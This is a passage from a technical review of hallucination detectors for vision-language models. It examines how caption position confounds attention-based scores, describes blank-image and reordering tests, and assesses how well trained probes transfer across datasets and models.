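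Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the late errors. A model may infer further objects from the ones it has already named. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise, for the end.

### Removing or replacing the earlier sentences

A score that rises through the caption does not necessarily depend on position, because the real risk rises too. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and rescored them after each of two edits:

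1. They removed all the complete sentences before the object. This moves the object forward, but also deletes everything those sentences said.
2. They replaced those sentences with vague ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This deletes most of the content but leaves the object about where it was.

If removal lowers a score by 1.0 and replacement lowers it by 0.3, position accounts for the other 0.7, or 70% of the drop. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the drop in the score based on attention to earlier caption words, and 93% for the score based on attention to the image.

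Some of this dependence arises because attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a model spread its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and the caption so far, ignoring the prompt. After 20 caption tokens, the image would get 576/596 of the attention, or 97%. After 100 tokens, it would get 85%, so an object mentioned later would look more likely to be hallucinated.

Scores based on the model's output probabilities instead stayed the same or rose when the earlier sentences were gone, probably because a word is harder to predict without its context. The direct effect of position was smaller on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, though the attention scores still depended on position.

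### The blank-image test

The blank-image test replaces the photograph with a plain grey image and keeps the caption and its labels the same. The researchers run the VLM on the caption again and recompute every detector's score. A detector that relies only on the picture should now score every object as unsupported. Because it can no longer tell real objects from invented ones, its AUPRC should fall to the level of guessing.

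These are the results of both tests for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Score based on | Drop due to position | AUPRC with a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to earlier caption words | 98% | Hardly changes |
| Attention to image patches | 93% | Hardly changes |
| Similarity to the prompt and selected patches | 67% | Just above guessing |
| Similarity to the closest image patch | 20% | Just above guessing |
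| Internal confidence | Score does not change | At or below guessing |
| Word probability or entropy | Score does not drop | At or below guessing |

Internal confidence passes the position test by design because it uses only the states at the image patches, which come before the caption and cannot be affected by it.

The third row shows that a detector can depend on both position and the image. The same is true of attention to the image on some other models. It performed worse with a grey image on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but it was less sensitive to the image on the newer Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers therefore have to repeat the test for each combination of detector and model.

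A probe that scores above chance when a grey image replaces the original is not necessarily faulty. The caption also contains evidence, since a model that has correctly described a kitchen is probably right about the refrigerator. But it is a warning sign if the probe scores almost as well with the grey image as with the original.

### Errors that persist without the picture

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to divide the hallucinations into two groups. They called a hallucination language-based if the model still predicted the same invented object with the grey image, and image-sensitive if the prediction changed.

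On the language-based group, every score that uses the model's internals beat the two output scores, word probability and entropy, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the image-sensitive group, the output scores did about as well as the best internal score and beat some of the other internal scores by up to 0.11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage of internal scores comes from detecting language-based hallucinations.

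The grouping method probably exaggerates this contrast. If the model picks the same word even with a grey image, the preceding text makes that word likely, so it probably had a high probability with the photograph too. A detector that flags improbable words will tend to miss it. The split therefore shows where output scores fail, but is weaker evidence of why internal scores succeed. The image-sensitive group is also mixed, because a grey image is so unusual that it may change some predictions for reasons unrelated to the original error.

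The position baseline also outperformed the output scores on some of the language-based errors, so a method can beat the output scores on those errors without using information from the image.

### Describing the smallest objects first

If an object's position in the caption predicts hallucination because models leave small objects for last, a prompt that changes this order should make position stop working as a predictor. Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least obvious elements first and the prominent objects afterwards. To keep the comparison fair, they mainly evaluated objects that appeared in both the new and the original captions of the same image.

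LLaVA-1.5-13B now hallucinated much earlier in its captions. The position baseline did no better than the output scores, and both attention scores fell to near chance. The scores based on similarity and internal confidence performed best. Both attention scores also did worse on the other models, but the drop was smaller on the three that do not use Vicuna.

This failure could occur in practice. A blind person may want to hear about a small obstacle before the large sofa behind it, and a detector tuned on ordinary captions could then be wrong about the objects that matter most to that person. Testing on more COCO captions would not have revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues tried random sampling and a prompt that asked for the most obvious objects first, but position stayed competitive because the objects appeared in much the same order.

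### What this implies for trained probes

Chen and colleagues tested scores with fixed formulas and deliberately excluded detectors that train a classifier on the model's signals, so any conclusion about supervised hidden-state probes is an inference. A probe could well learn to use position, which is a good predictor of the labels, but it can also learn to use the image, something a fixed attention score may be unable to do.

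One experiment in the study comes closer to a trained probe. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and then added the seven scores in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| Also both attention scores | 0.53 |
| Also both similarity scores | 0.61 |
| Also internal confidence | 0.66 |
| Also word probability and entropy | 0.71 |

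The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, about 0.06 above position alone. The attention scores added little because they mostly repeated the information in position. The inputs that helped were those whose performance fell to about chance with a grey image, so their contribution probably depends on the image.

The closest result for a hidden-state classifier comes from Sun and colleagues, whose network did nearly as well when they trained it on states computed without the image. They trained a new classifier for each condition, so their result measures how much the text alone can predict. The blank-image test keeps one probe fixed and measures how much its scores depend on the image, so a probe could pass one test and fail the other.

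The masking experiment by Li and colleagues is more precise because it covers one object instead of blanking the whole picture. The prompt always asked whether the same object was present, so its wording could not give away the answer. The experiment would be a very good test of whether the probe relies on the image if some of the test images left the object visible.

Wang and Lai use a grey image to produce some of their training labels. This encourages their probe to learn whether a word depends on the picture, but it does not test whether the probe has learned this.

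### The claim about middle-layer attention

The most detailed evidence on position in a trained detector comes from a dispute about attention. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed the image-attention score that did badly in the tests above. They generated captions for 2,000 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, then compared the score, computed over layers 5 to 18, for 4,397 real object tokens and 1,842 hallucinated ones.

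Real objects received clearly more attention than hallucinated ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these layers transfer visual information to the object token, and that layers 19 to 26 then interpret it. Weak attention in the earlier layers would leave the token with too little visual information, which could lead to a hallucination. The score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.74.

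They also trained a small neural network on the attention from every head separately. Using layers 5 to 18, it reached an AUROC of 0.902. Layers 0 to 4 were almost as good, at 0.896, which is surprising if the decisive step happens in the middle layers. Position could explain some of this, because the growing caption takes attention away from the image in early layers too.

When Jiang and colleagues then raised the attention to the image in layers 5 to 18 during generation, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 53% to 25%. This shows that attention affects what the model writes, but not that the amount of attention identifies the invented words, because an intervention can make the whole caption more cautious.

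### How position reverses the comparison

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the attention comparison on 5,000 COCO images, but compared tokens at the same position. At most positions, hallucinated objects received at least as much attention as real ones. Real objects received more attention only when the researchers pooled all positions.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when the data are pooled. Suppose a set of captions contains 400 grounded and 100 hallucinated mentions, with these average levels of attention to the image:

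| Place in the caption | Grounded mentions | Their attention | Hallucinated mentions | Their attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 300 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.32 |
| Late | 100 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.12 |
| All | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated mentions get more attention than accurate ones in both the early and late parts of the caption. But their overall average is lower because most of them come late, where attention is low for every word.

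The paradox can also make a useless detector look useful. Suppose every mention has the average attention of its group, and a detector treats low attention as suspicious. Within both the early and the late mentions, it ranks every pair of a hallucinated and a grounded mention in the wrong order. But it correctly ranks the 80 late hallucinations above the 300 early grounded mentions. These make up 24,000 of the 40,000 pairs, so its overall AUROC is 0.60. A detector that used only whether a mention was early or late would have a higher AUROC, 0.78.

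Repetition is a second complication. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object, and they tend to repeat real objects but mention hallucinated ones only once. Hallucinated mentions are therefore more often first mentions, which raises the average attention to the image during them. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

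Their measure differs slightly from Jiang and colleagues' because it averages the attention to the 20 most attended image patches instead of summing the attention to all patches. The reply would be stronger if it used the original score, but Chen and colleagues tested that score and reached a similar conclusion about LLaVA.

### Keeping position without letting it dominate

Position helps predict whether a mention is correct as long as future captions resemble the training captions, so discarding it would waste information. Zohrabi and colleagues instead give it to a separate model. One network estimates f, the probability that a mention is correct, from attention and output signals. A much smaller network estimates g, the probability that the mention is correct given only its position and how often the caption repeats the object.

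They train the first network on balanced data. For each combination of position and repetition, they repeat examples from the rarer class until correct and hallucinated mentions are equally common. The network receives position as an input, but position no longer predicts the label, so the network cannot use it as a shortcut.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two estimates. Let x stand for the internal signals and e for position and repetition. The odds that a mention is correct are

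p / (1 − p) = [P(x | correct, e) / P(x | hallucinated, e)] · [g / (1 − g)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, says how much more likely these signals are for a correct mention than for a hallucinated one in the same place. In the balanced data, g is always 0.5, so the second factor equals 1. The output of the first network therefore gives the likelihood ratio directly:

f / (1 − f) = P(x | correct, e) / P(x | hallucinated, e)

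Substituting this into the first equation and solving for p gives

p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals give f = 0.7. If 85% of mentions in that part of the caption are correct, then

p = 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.045) = 0.93

If only half of them are correct, g = 0.5 and p = 0.70. The same internal evidence gives a hallucination risk of 0.07 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

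The final score thus still uses position, but researchers can see how much position contributes and adjust that contribution. If a new prompt puts small objects first, they could re-estimate g from a fairly small labelled sample and keep f, provided that the internal signals still mean the same thing at each position.

### Position tests on a trained detector

HaloProbe's first network has two layers and 4,102 inputs, nearly all of them averages and entropies of attention in individual heads. It does not use hidden states, but its results are more relevant here than those of a fixed formula because it is a trained detector with about as many inputs as a linear probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

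The full system's AUROC was 0.918 on Shikra and 0.936 on MiniGPT-4, close to its 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. To find out which inputs mattered, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced some of them with random noise. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Informative inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.935 |
| Attention and output signals | 0.921 |
| Output signals, position and repetition | 0.828 |
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |

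The detector beats position and repetition by 0.118. Attention is therefore informative when a classifier can weigh each head separately, even though the average over heads and layers is misleading. But the 0.921 in the second row may still depend on position, because the network can infer a token's position from its attention.

Balancing the test set is a better check, because position alone then scores only 0.5. Zohrabi and colleagues ran it on the first network, without the correction for g:

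| Training data | Natural test set | Position-balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| Balanced | 0.923 | 0.877 |

The AUROC fell by about 0.046, so position contributed, but almost 90% of the margin over guessing remained. This result is much more reassuring than those for the fixed attention scores.

Balanced training, however, made almost no difference to the ranking. It did raise accuracy on the balanced test set from 72.5% to 77.6%, probably because the network trained on natural data, where most mentions are correct, flags too few.

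The hardest test reversed the usual pattern by using hallucinated mentions from positions 10 to 30 and correct ones from positions 110 to 130. The full system classified 62.3% of these mentions correctly on average, compared with 52.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Both figures are low. A detector that labelled every mention as correct would average 50% over the two groups, so the low accuracy could come from either poor ranking of the mentions or just an unsuitable threshold, which could be distinguished by measuring AUROC.

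These tests rule out position as the main explanation, but they don't establish that the detector uses the image. It could still rely on which kinds of object LLaVA tends to invent, or on how well a word fits the preceding text. The blank-image test would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Using HaloProbe to choose captions

Zohrabi and colleagues used the detector to steer generation without changing the VLM's internals. Their beam search works as follows:

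1. The VLM samples five possible continuations of 20 tokens each.
2. HaloProbe classifies every object mention in each continuation as hallucinated or correct.
3. The system computes S = H + h − 0.1(C + c) for each continuation. H and C are the numbers of mentions classified as hallucinated and correct, and h and c are the sums of the detector's confidence in those two groups.
4. It keeps the continuation with the lowest S and repeats the process until the caption ends.

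A continuation with one flagged object at a confidence of 0.8 and three accepted objects at 0.9 each gets S = 1.8 − 0.57 = 1.23. A continuation with a single accepted object at 0.9 gets a lower score, −0.19, and is selected even though it describes less of the picture. Roughly ten accepted objects are needed to offset one flagged object.

Compared with ordinary beam search on 500 COCO images, the results were:

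| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% → 25.2% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 74.6 → 76.1 |
| Shikra | 44.2% → 19.6% | 13.6% → 5.8% | 74.5 → 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.6% → 10.3% | 10.5% → 4.1% | 69.2 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8% → 15.6% | 7.9% → 4.9% | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6% → 15.0% | 9.5% → 5.2% | 73.7 → 74.0 |

F1 here combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image, with coverage, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention. It stayed about the same, so the captions did not improve just by leaving out most objects. They may still omit somewhat more, because higher precision can offset lower coverage.

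The method also avoids a side effect of changing attention directly. When Zohrabi and colleagues tried such an intervention on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average length of the longest repeated passage in a caption rose from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens, and some captions repeated the same phrase over and over. However, the computation the beam search requires grows with the number of continuations.

A second version lets LLaVA finish its caption and then has GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged. With greedy decoding, this cut the share of captions with an invented object from 51.6% to 17.6%. Removing parts of the detector had very different effects on the two versions:

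| Detector | Beam search | Deletion after greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Full HaloProbe | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| Without attention | 26.4% | 20.0% |
| Without position and repetition | 29.2% | 37.4% |
| Without balanced training and the correction | 25.5% | 28.8% |

Attention was by far the most useful input for detection, but removing it hardly affected the captions. Removing position and repetition harmed them much more, especially when GPT-5 deleted the flagged objects. Much of the reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from deleting objects that appear late and only once.

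This comparison is hard to interpret because it counts only the invented objects that remain. A detector that flags more mentions will leave fewer invented objects, even if it also deletes many real ones. A fair control would delete the same number of mentions based only on their position and repetition, then compare how many real objects each method deletes.

### A checklist for trained probes

Five tests cover the main ways in which a probe can score well without relying on the image:

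| Test | How to run it | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | Rank mentions by position, or train a small model on position and repetition | The probe is hardly better, or its AUROC is near 0.5 among mentions at similar positions |
| Question-only baseline | Train the same kind of classifier on the question without the image | It scores nearly as well as the full probe |
| Blank image | Keep the probe, text and labels, but replace the picture with grey | The AUROC hardly falls |
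| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer | The AUROC is clearly above 0.5 |
| Reordered captions | Rearrange the sentences, or prompt for small objects first | The scores follow the new positions, or the AUROC drops sharply |

The position baseline is meant for captions, and the question-only baseline for answers to questions. The question-only baseline matters because VLMs can often answer without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that uses the term "mirage" for a model's confident and often correct answer to a question about an image it never received. A probe could learn to recognise such questions and predict that the model will answer them correctly, without using any visual evidence. *Mirage Probes* uses contrasting pairs of examples to keep surface features from hiding the signal of interest. The CLIP baseline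 discussed earlier is another way to test how much can be predicted from the question alone.

A large drop on the blank-image test suggests that the probe relies on the image but does not prove it. Grey images produce hidden states unlike any in the training data, and the probe may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one avoids this problem. Covering only the object being tested is better, because the rest of the scene stays the same. The probe's risk score should then rise for the covered object and stay about the same for the others.

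Shuffled labels leave the probe nothing to learn, so an AUROC well above 0.5 indicates a mistake in the procedure. If the test set has 250 hallucinated and 750 grounded mentions, all independent, chance alone will put the AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of runs. A higher value can arise if researchers pick the best of many layers on the test set. To detect overlap between training and test images, researchers can give all the mentions from one image the same random label. The probe can then beat 0.5 consistently only by recognising images from its training set.

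The reordering test changes the example caption to "A bottle and a book lie on the floor. A man sits on a chair with a laptop and a cup beside him." The VLM reads the new text with the same photograph, and the labels don't change. Some change in the scores is normal because each word now has a different context. But if, across many such captions, the risk falls for objects moved earlier, like the bottle, and rises for objects moved later, like the man, the probe is mostly measuring position.

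## Moving a probe to new datasets and new models

A probe may rely on the image for one VLM and one set of photographs and still fail on others. This matters because labels are expensive, and a probe that worked everywhere would need them only once. Some researchers report that probes transfer with hardly any loss, while others find that they drop to guessing. Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for three situations:

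| Situation | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The images, the questions or the kind of text | The VLM and the probe |
| Moved weights | The VLM whose hidden states the probe reads | The probe's weights |
| New writer | The model that wrote the text | The VLM that reads the text, and the probe |

Suppose a team trains a probe on LLaVA's hidden states for COCO captions. Applying the probe to LLaVA's answers about medical scans tests whether it transfers to a new dataset. Applying it to Qwen's hidden states tests whether the same weights work on a new model. If LLaVA instead processes a caption that Qwen wrote, the probe still uses LLaVA's hidden states, and only the source of the caption changes.

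Training a new probe for each dataset and model does not test whether a probe transfers to new ones. Miyazato and colleagues write that EnsemHalDet generalises well across models and datasets, but they trained separate detectors for every combination. Kogilathota and colleagues randomly split a single pool of questions, which does not test transfer to a new dataset either.

### The same model on new data

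A probe's score on a new benchmark can be compared with its score on the benchmark it was trained on, or with the score of a probe trained on the new benchmark. Suppose a probe trained on benchmark A scores 0.95 on A and 0.70 on B. The difference of 0.25 includes any difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. If a probe trained on B scores 0.78 on B, then training on A instead of B lowers the score on B by only 0.08.

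This distinction affects how to interpret a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained detectors on the version of POPE that asks about frequently occurring objects, then tested them on other benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The simple last-layer probe did 32.4% worse on M-HalDetect, which consists of human-marked captions, while VIB-Probe's performance dropped less. Moving from POPE to M-HalDetect is a large change of format, from short answers to passages of a description.

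But M-HalDetect is also harder than POPE. When Zhang and colleagues trained the last-layer probe on M-HalDetect itself, its AUPRC was 0.70, 26% below its 0.945 on POPE. If the 32.4% drop is in AUPRC, the transferred probe scored about 0.64, only 0.06 less than the probe trained on M-HalDetect. If the drop is in AUROC, the transferred probe also scored about 0.64, but training on M-HalDetect would have given 0.77, a difference of 0.13. Both estimates are rough because the POPE scores are averages over its three versions.

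More figures are available for text-only models. Luan and colleagues trained probes on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and tested them on two other question-answering datasets, CoQA and PopQA. In eight comparisons, they scored 5 to 21 percentage points lower than probes trained on those datasets, with an average gap of 14 points. *ICR Probe* (2025) describes a detector that tracks how hidden states change across layers. Its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% on unseen datasets, compared with 10.2% and 11.7% for two earlier hidden-state probes.

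A probe does not always perform worse on a new subject. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied text-only models that write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the names, dates and citations in these answers by checking them with a web search. On Llama-3.1-8B, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.854 on general-knowledge prompts and 0.856 on medical prompts, which they had left out of training.

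The form of the text mattered more. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. In the opposite direction, the gap was less than 0.05. A trivia answer contains only one claim, while a long answer mixes true and false statements, so a probe has to find the false ones. If VLMs behave similarly, probes should transfer better from captions to short answers than from short answers to captions, but Zhang and colleagues tested only transfer from short answers to captions.

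### Why the weights do not fit another model

A probe's weights apply to numbered entries of the hidden state, and the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping the first two entries in every layer of a VLM, and changing all its weights to match, would leave its output text unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information in the same entries.

The probe from the first worked example has w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.5. For the hidden state (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) at "bottle", it gave a hallucination probability of 0.82. Suppose a second model holds the same information with the first two entries swapped, as (−0.3, 0.8, 0.4). Then

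w·h + b = −0.45 − 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −2.35, and p = σ(−2.35) ≈ 0.09.

The hidden state still contains all the information, but the probe now accepts the bottle. Swapping the probe's first two weights would fix this. The relation between real models' hidden states is unknown and probably more complicated than a change of order. One model may also represent distinctions that the other doesn't, and then no conversion of coordinates is enough. If the hidden states differ in length, the probe can't compute w·h.

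In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in text-only models. For each of five pairs of models, they trained a small neural network as a detector on one model's hidden states and applied it to the other's. The AUROC was 0.47 to 0.52, about what random guessing would give. For each of 5,000 examples, they also looked up the ten examples with the most similar features in each model. On average, the two models shared only 0.3 to 1.1 of the ten. Chance would give 0.02, so the models organise the examples somewhat alike, but not enough for the detector to transfer.

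Distances between hidden states may avoid the problem, because they don't change when a model's coordinates are reordered or rotated. Deng and colleagues measured the distances between the states of different tokens in a question and its answer, and used them as weights when averaging the states. Detectors trained on these averages transferred with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67. This is well above chance, but perplexity, which needs only the model's token probabilities and no training, scored about 0.63. The averages still consist of hidden-state entries, which do change under reordering or rotation, so the stability of the distances cannot fully explain the transfer. Comparing the weighted averages with unweighted ones over the same tokens would show how much the distances contribute.

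For VLMs, *HALMES* (2026) reports smaller losses when detectors move between a Qwen and an InternVL model. AUROC fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. These detectors appear to use attention patterns, which may be easier to compare across models than hidden-state entries. For example, the amount of attention to the image means the same thing in any model, even if its usual level differs.

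The transferred detectors flagged about 34% of the normal passages. In the Qwen-to-InternVL direction, they also caught 93% of the hallucination-prone passages. If 10% of passages were hallucination-prone, fewer than a quarter of the flags would be correct. A new threshold could reduce the false alarms, but it would miss more hallucinations and could not restore the AUROC.

### TruthPrInt's probe

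Duan and colleagues tried to make hidden states transferable between VLMs. Their system, TruthPrInt, combines a probe for object words with an alignment method called ComnHallu and a decoder that rewrites sentences containing flagged objects.

Duan and colleagues define an object token as the one that completes a noun. The probe reads the state at the token before each object token, so it can flag an object before the model finishes writing the noun. If the noun has several tokens, the model has already written part of it by then.

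The labels come from the 3,439 image descriptions discussed earlier, from the CC-SBU-Align dataset. The probe is a three-layer perceptron with about 533,000 parameters. It reads layer 16 and reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, then 64, then a single score. For MiniGPT-4, Duan and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of 5,432 states, half of them hallucinated, and used the rest for validation. They describe splitting the data by state, not by image, so objects from the same caption could be in both sets.

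The overall accuracy was modest. When Duan and colleagues labelled the top-scoring half of the states "hallucinated", more than 20% of all the labels were wrong. The highest scores were much more reliable. To measure this, they use the positive likelihood ratio:

LR+ = true-positive rate / false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught about 20% of the hallucinations. If 100 of 1,000 object mentions were hallucinated, it would flag 20 of them, along with 9 of the 900 grounded ones. About 69% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 80 hallucinations.

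The ratio is also uncertain because MiniGPT-4's validation set has only about 543 grounded states, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about five false alarms. Another sample of the same size could easily have produced two or nine at the same threshold, which would change the ratio a lot.

### How ComnHallu aligns two sets of states

ComnHallu needs unlabelled hidden states from the new model or dataset. Let T stand for the training states and S for the new ones. The method has five steps:

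1. Subtract the average state of each set from its members, then scale every state to length 1: h̃ = (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖.
2. For each set, find the 64 directions along which its states vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and they form the columns of K_T and K_S.
3. Compute M = K_Sᵀ K_T, which contains the dot product of every direction in K_S with every direction in K_T.
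4. Represent each training state by the 64 numbers K_Tᵀ h̃, and each new state by the 64 numbers (K_S M)ᵀ h̃.
5. Train the probe on the shortened training states and apply it to the shortened new ones.

With two-number states and one direction per set, the calculation is short. Suppose the hallucinated training states lie at (1, 0) and the grounded ones at (−1, 0). Then K_T = (1, 0), and the probe flags any state with a positive value. Suppose the new model's states vary mostly along K_S = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product gives M = 0.8, and the aligned direction is

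K_S M = (0.64, 0.48).

A hallucinated state from the new model is (−0.28, 0.96) after centring and scaling. Without alignment, the probe reads its value along (1, 0), which is −0.28, and accepts the object. With alignment, the value is

−0.28 × 0.64 + 0.96 × 0.48 = 0.28,

and the probe flags it. The alignment helped by discarding the part of the state that lay outside the new model's main direction. That part had made the first entry negative.

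In the alignment matrix, K_S K_Sᵀ removes everything outside the new model's 64 main directions, and K_Tᵀ projects what is left onto the training model's directions. The method never works out which entries of the two models correspond. It compares them by position, the first entry of one with the first entry of the other, and so on. If K_S were (0, 1) in the example, M would be 0 and every new state would get the same value. ComnHallu can therefore refine a correspondence that already exists between two models' coordinates, but it cannot discover one.

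The method as written also requires hidden states of equal length, because K_Sᵀ K_T is otherwise undefined. But Duan and colleagues apply it from MiniGPT-4 to Qwen2-VL-7B, whose states are shorter. They say that projecting the states to 64 numbers handles the difference, but their formula for M does not cover states of different lengths.

To test detection, they trained the probe on one VLM's states for the CC-SBU-Align images and set thresholds on that data for chosen false-positive rates. They then applied both to a different VLM's captions for COCO images, for example moving from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA-1.5. They report that the original states transferred poorly, while the aligned states kept false alarms low relative to the hallucinations caught. They plot these results as curves but give no table of values. Because the model and the dataset changed together, we also can't tell how much each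 contributed to the original states' drop in performance.

### Going back to an earlier word

TruthPrInt's decoder starts from the idea that an earlier word can force a hallucination. Duan and colleagues give the example of a picture that shows only a dog. Once the model has written that the dog is running "to", the sentence needs a destination, and the model may invent a house. The decoder therefore tries to change the earlier word:

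1. The model writes a sentence, and the probe checks each object in it.
2. If the probe flags an object, the decoder goes back to the position in the sentence where the model's preferred token had the lowest probability.
3. It takes the next most probable token there and lets the model finish the sentence again.
4. It repeats this up to five times. If the probe still flags an object, the decoder takes the attempt with the fewest flags, returns to the first flagged object and replaces it with the model's second choice. It does the same at any later flagged object.

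The evidence for going back to a low-confidence token is contradictory. For each object, Duan and colleagues found the lowest token confidence earlier in the same sentence. For MiniGPT-4, it averaged 0.39 before hallucinated objects and 0.31 before real ones, and it was also higher before hallucinated objects in the other two models they tested. They conclude that low confidence tends to precede hallucinations, but their figures show the opposite, unless they swapped the columns. The decoder could still work, because any rewrite gives the model another chance to avoid the object.

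In the caption experiments, a probe trained on MiniGPT-4's aligned states guided all five VLMs. On COCO images, the results were:

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5% → 16.9% | 11.7% → 7.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% → 10.3% | 6.1% → 3.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.6% → 11.1% | 8.6% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.0% → 6.2% | 4.9% → 3.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 13.2% → 3.2% | 4.8% → 3.0% |

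The starting rate for LLaVA-1.5 is much lower than the roughly 50% in other studies, so the captions were probably shorter.

InternVL improves most in the first column, but part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. The first rate divided by the second equals the number of object mentions per caption divided by the number of invented mentions per affected caption. For InternVL, this ratio fell from 2.75 to 1.07. Unless the affected captions each contained many more invented mentions, InternVL named far fewer objects with TruthPrInt. For MiniGPT-4, the ratio fell only from 2.5 to 2.2, which is consistent with Duan and colleagues' report that the number of objects stayed close to the number under ordinary decoding.

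The choice of layer had an irregular effect. With probes on layers 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 of MiniGPT-4, the share of captions with an invented object was 24.2%, 10.4%, 15.4%, 10.0% and 11.8% respectively. Layer 16, the default, did worse than layers 14 and 18. The decoder used the same threshold of 0.4 for every layer, so the differences may partly reflect how many objects each probe flagged.

The benefit did not extend to direct questions. On the original yes/no version of POPE, MiniGPT-4's precision rose only from 60.7% to 61.0%.

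### A shared direction or matched distributions

ComnHallu gives both sets of states the same average and scale, which could explain much of the gain more simply than Duan and colleagues' conclusion that different VLMs share "truthful directions". Suppose the new model's scores rank every object correctly but are all much higher than the training model's. At the old threshold, the probe flags every object, so the true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1 and LR+ is 1. Subtracting the average could fix this without changing the probe's direction. An AUROC for the unaligned states would show whether the ranking or only the threshold had failed.

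But matching the distributions can't explain why a probe ranks objects correctly. In the two-dimensional example, if the new model's hallucinated and grounded states were swapped and there were equal numbers of each, the average and the main direction would stay the same. ComnHallu would then produce the same alignment, and the probe would get every object wrong. So if aligned probes consistently rank hallucinations higher, the two models' coordinates must correspond in some way.

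A probe that works across models need not have learned a representation of truth. A probe trained on MiniGPT-4 that had learned to use position in the caption might also work on LLaVA, if both models represent position similarly. Using the leading eigenvectors doesn't select for truth either. Duan and colleagues say that these directions preserve the information about hallucination because the hidden states vary most along them, but topic, grammar and position may account for most of that variation.

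Three controls would help separate the explanations. Centring and scaling the states without applying the alignment matrix M would show what M adds. Randomly rotating the new model's states before alignment would keep all distances but destroy any correspondence between coordinates, so a probe that depends on a shared direction should then fail. Comparing only objects at similar positions would test whether the shared signal is position. The caption results also lack a comparison with the same decoder using an unaligned probe, or random flags at the same rate.

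### One model reads what another wrote

The problem of coordinates does not arise when a probe stays with the model it was trained on and only the text comes from another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five text-only models, then ran every model on answers written by the others. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. This does not conflict with Deng and colleagues' near-chance results, because each probe still received hidden states from the model it was trained on.

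Obeso and colleagues trained these probes along with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the reader processes the text, so a plain linear probe might lose more performance. Larger readers detected errors better. Text from larger writers was harder to check, which Obeso and colleagues suggest may be because it includes correct facts that a smaller reader hasn't learned. A VLM that checks a caption can use the image as evidence, but could have similar difficulty with details too small for it to recognise.

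In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) designed a text-only detector around a fixed model, called the observer, that processes source passages, a question and a finished response. A linear probe takes the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the response, and estimates whether the passages support the response. They tested four observers, each with its own probe, on RAGTruth, a benchmark with responses from six models, and the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894.

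To test the probe on text from an unfamiliar model, Rathmayr and colleagues left the responses of one of the six models out of training. This alone makes the test too easy, because RAGTruth contains responses from all six models to the same prompts, so the probe would still have trained on the test prompts. When they also removed those prompts from training, the AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average. They estimate that an unfamiliar model lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

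New data caused larger and less predictable losses. On HaluEval, another text-only benchmark, the same probes obtained these AUROCs across the four observers:

| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | Not included | 0.682–0.804 |

Training a probe on summaries did not ensure good results on summaries from a different benchmark. Rathmayr and colleagues did not train probes on HaluEval, so some of the drop may come from harder examples or different labelling rules.

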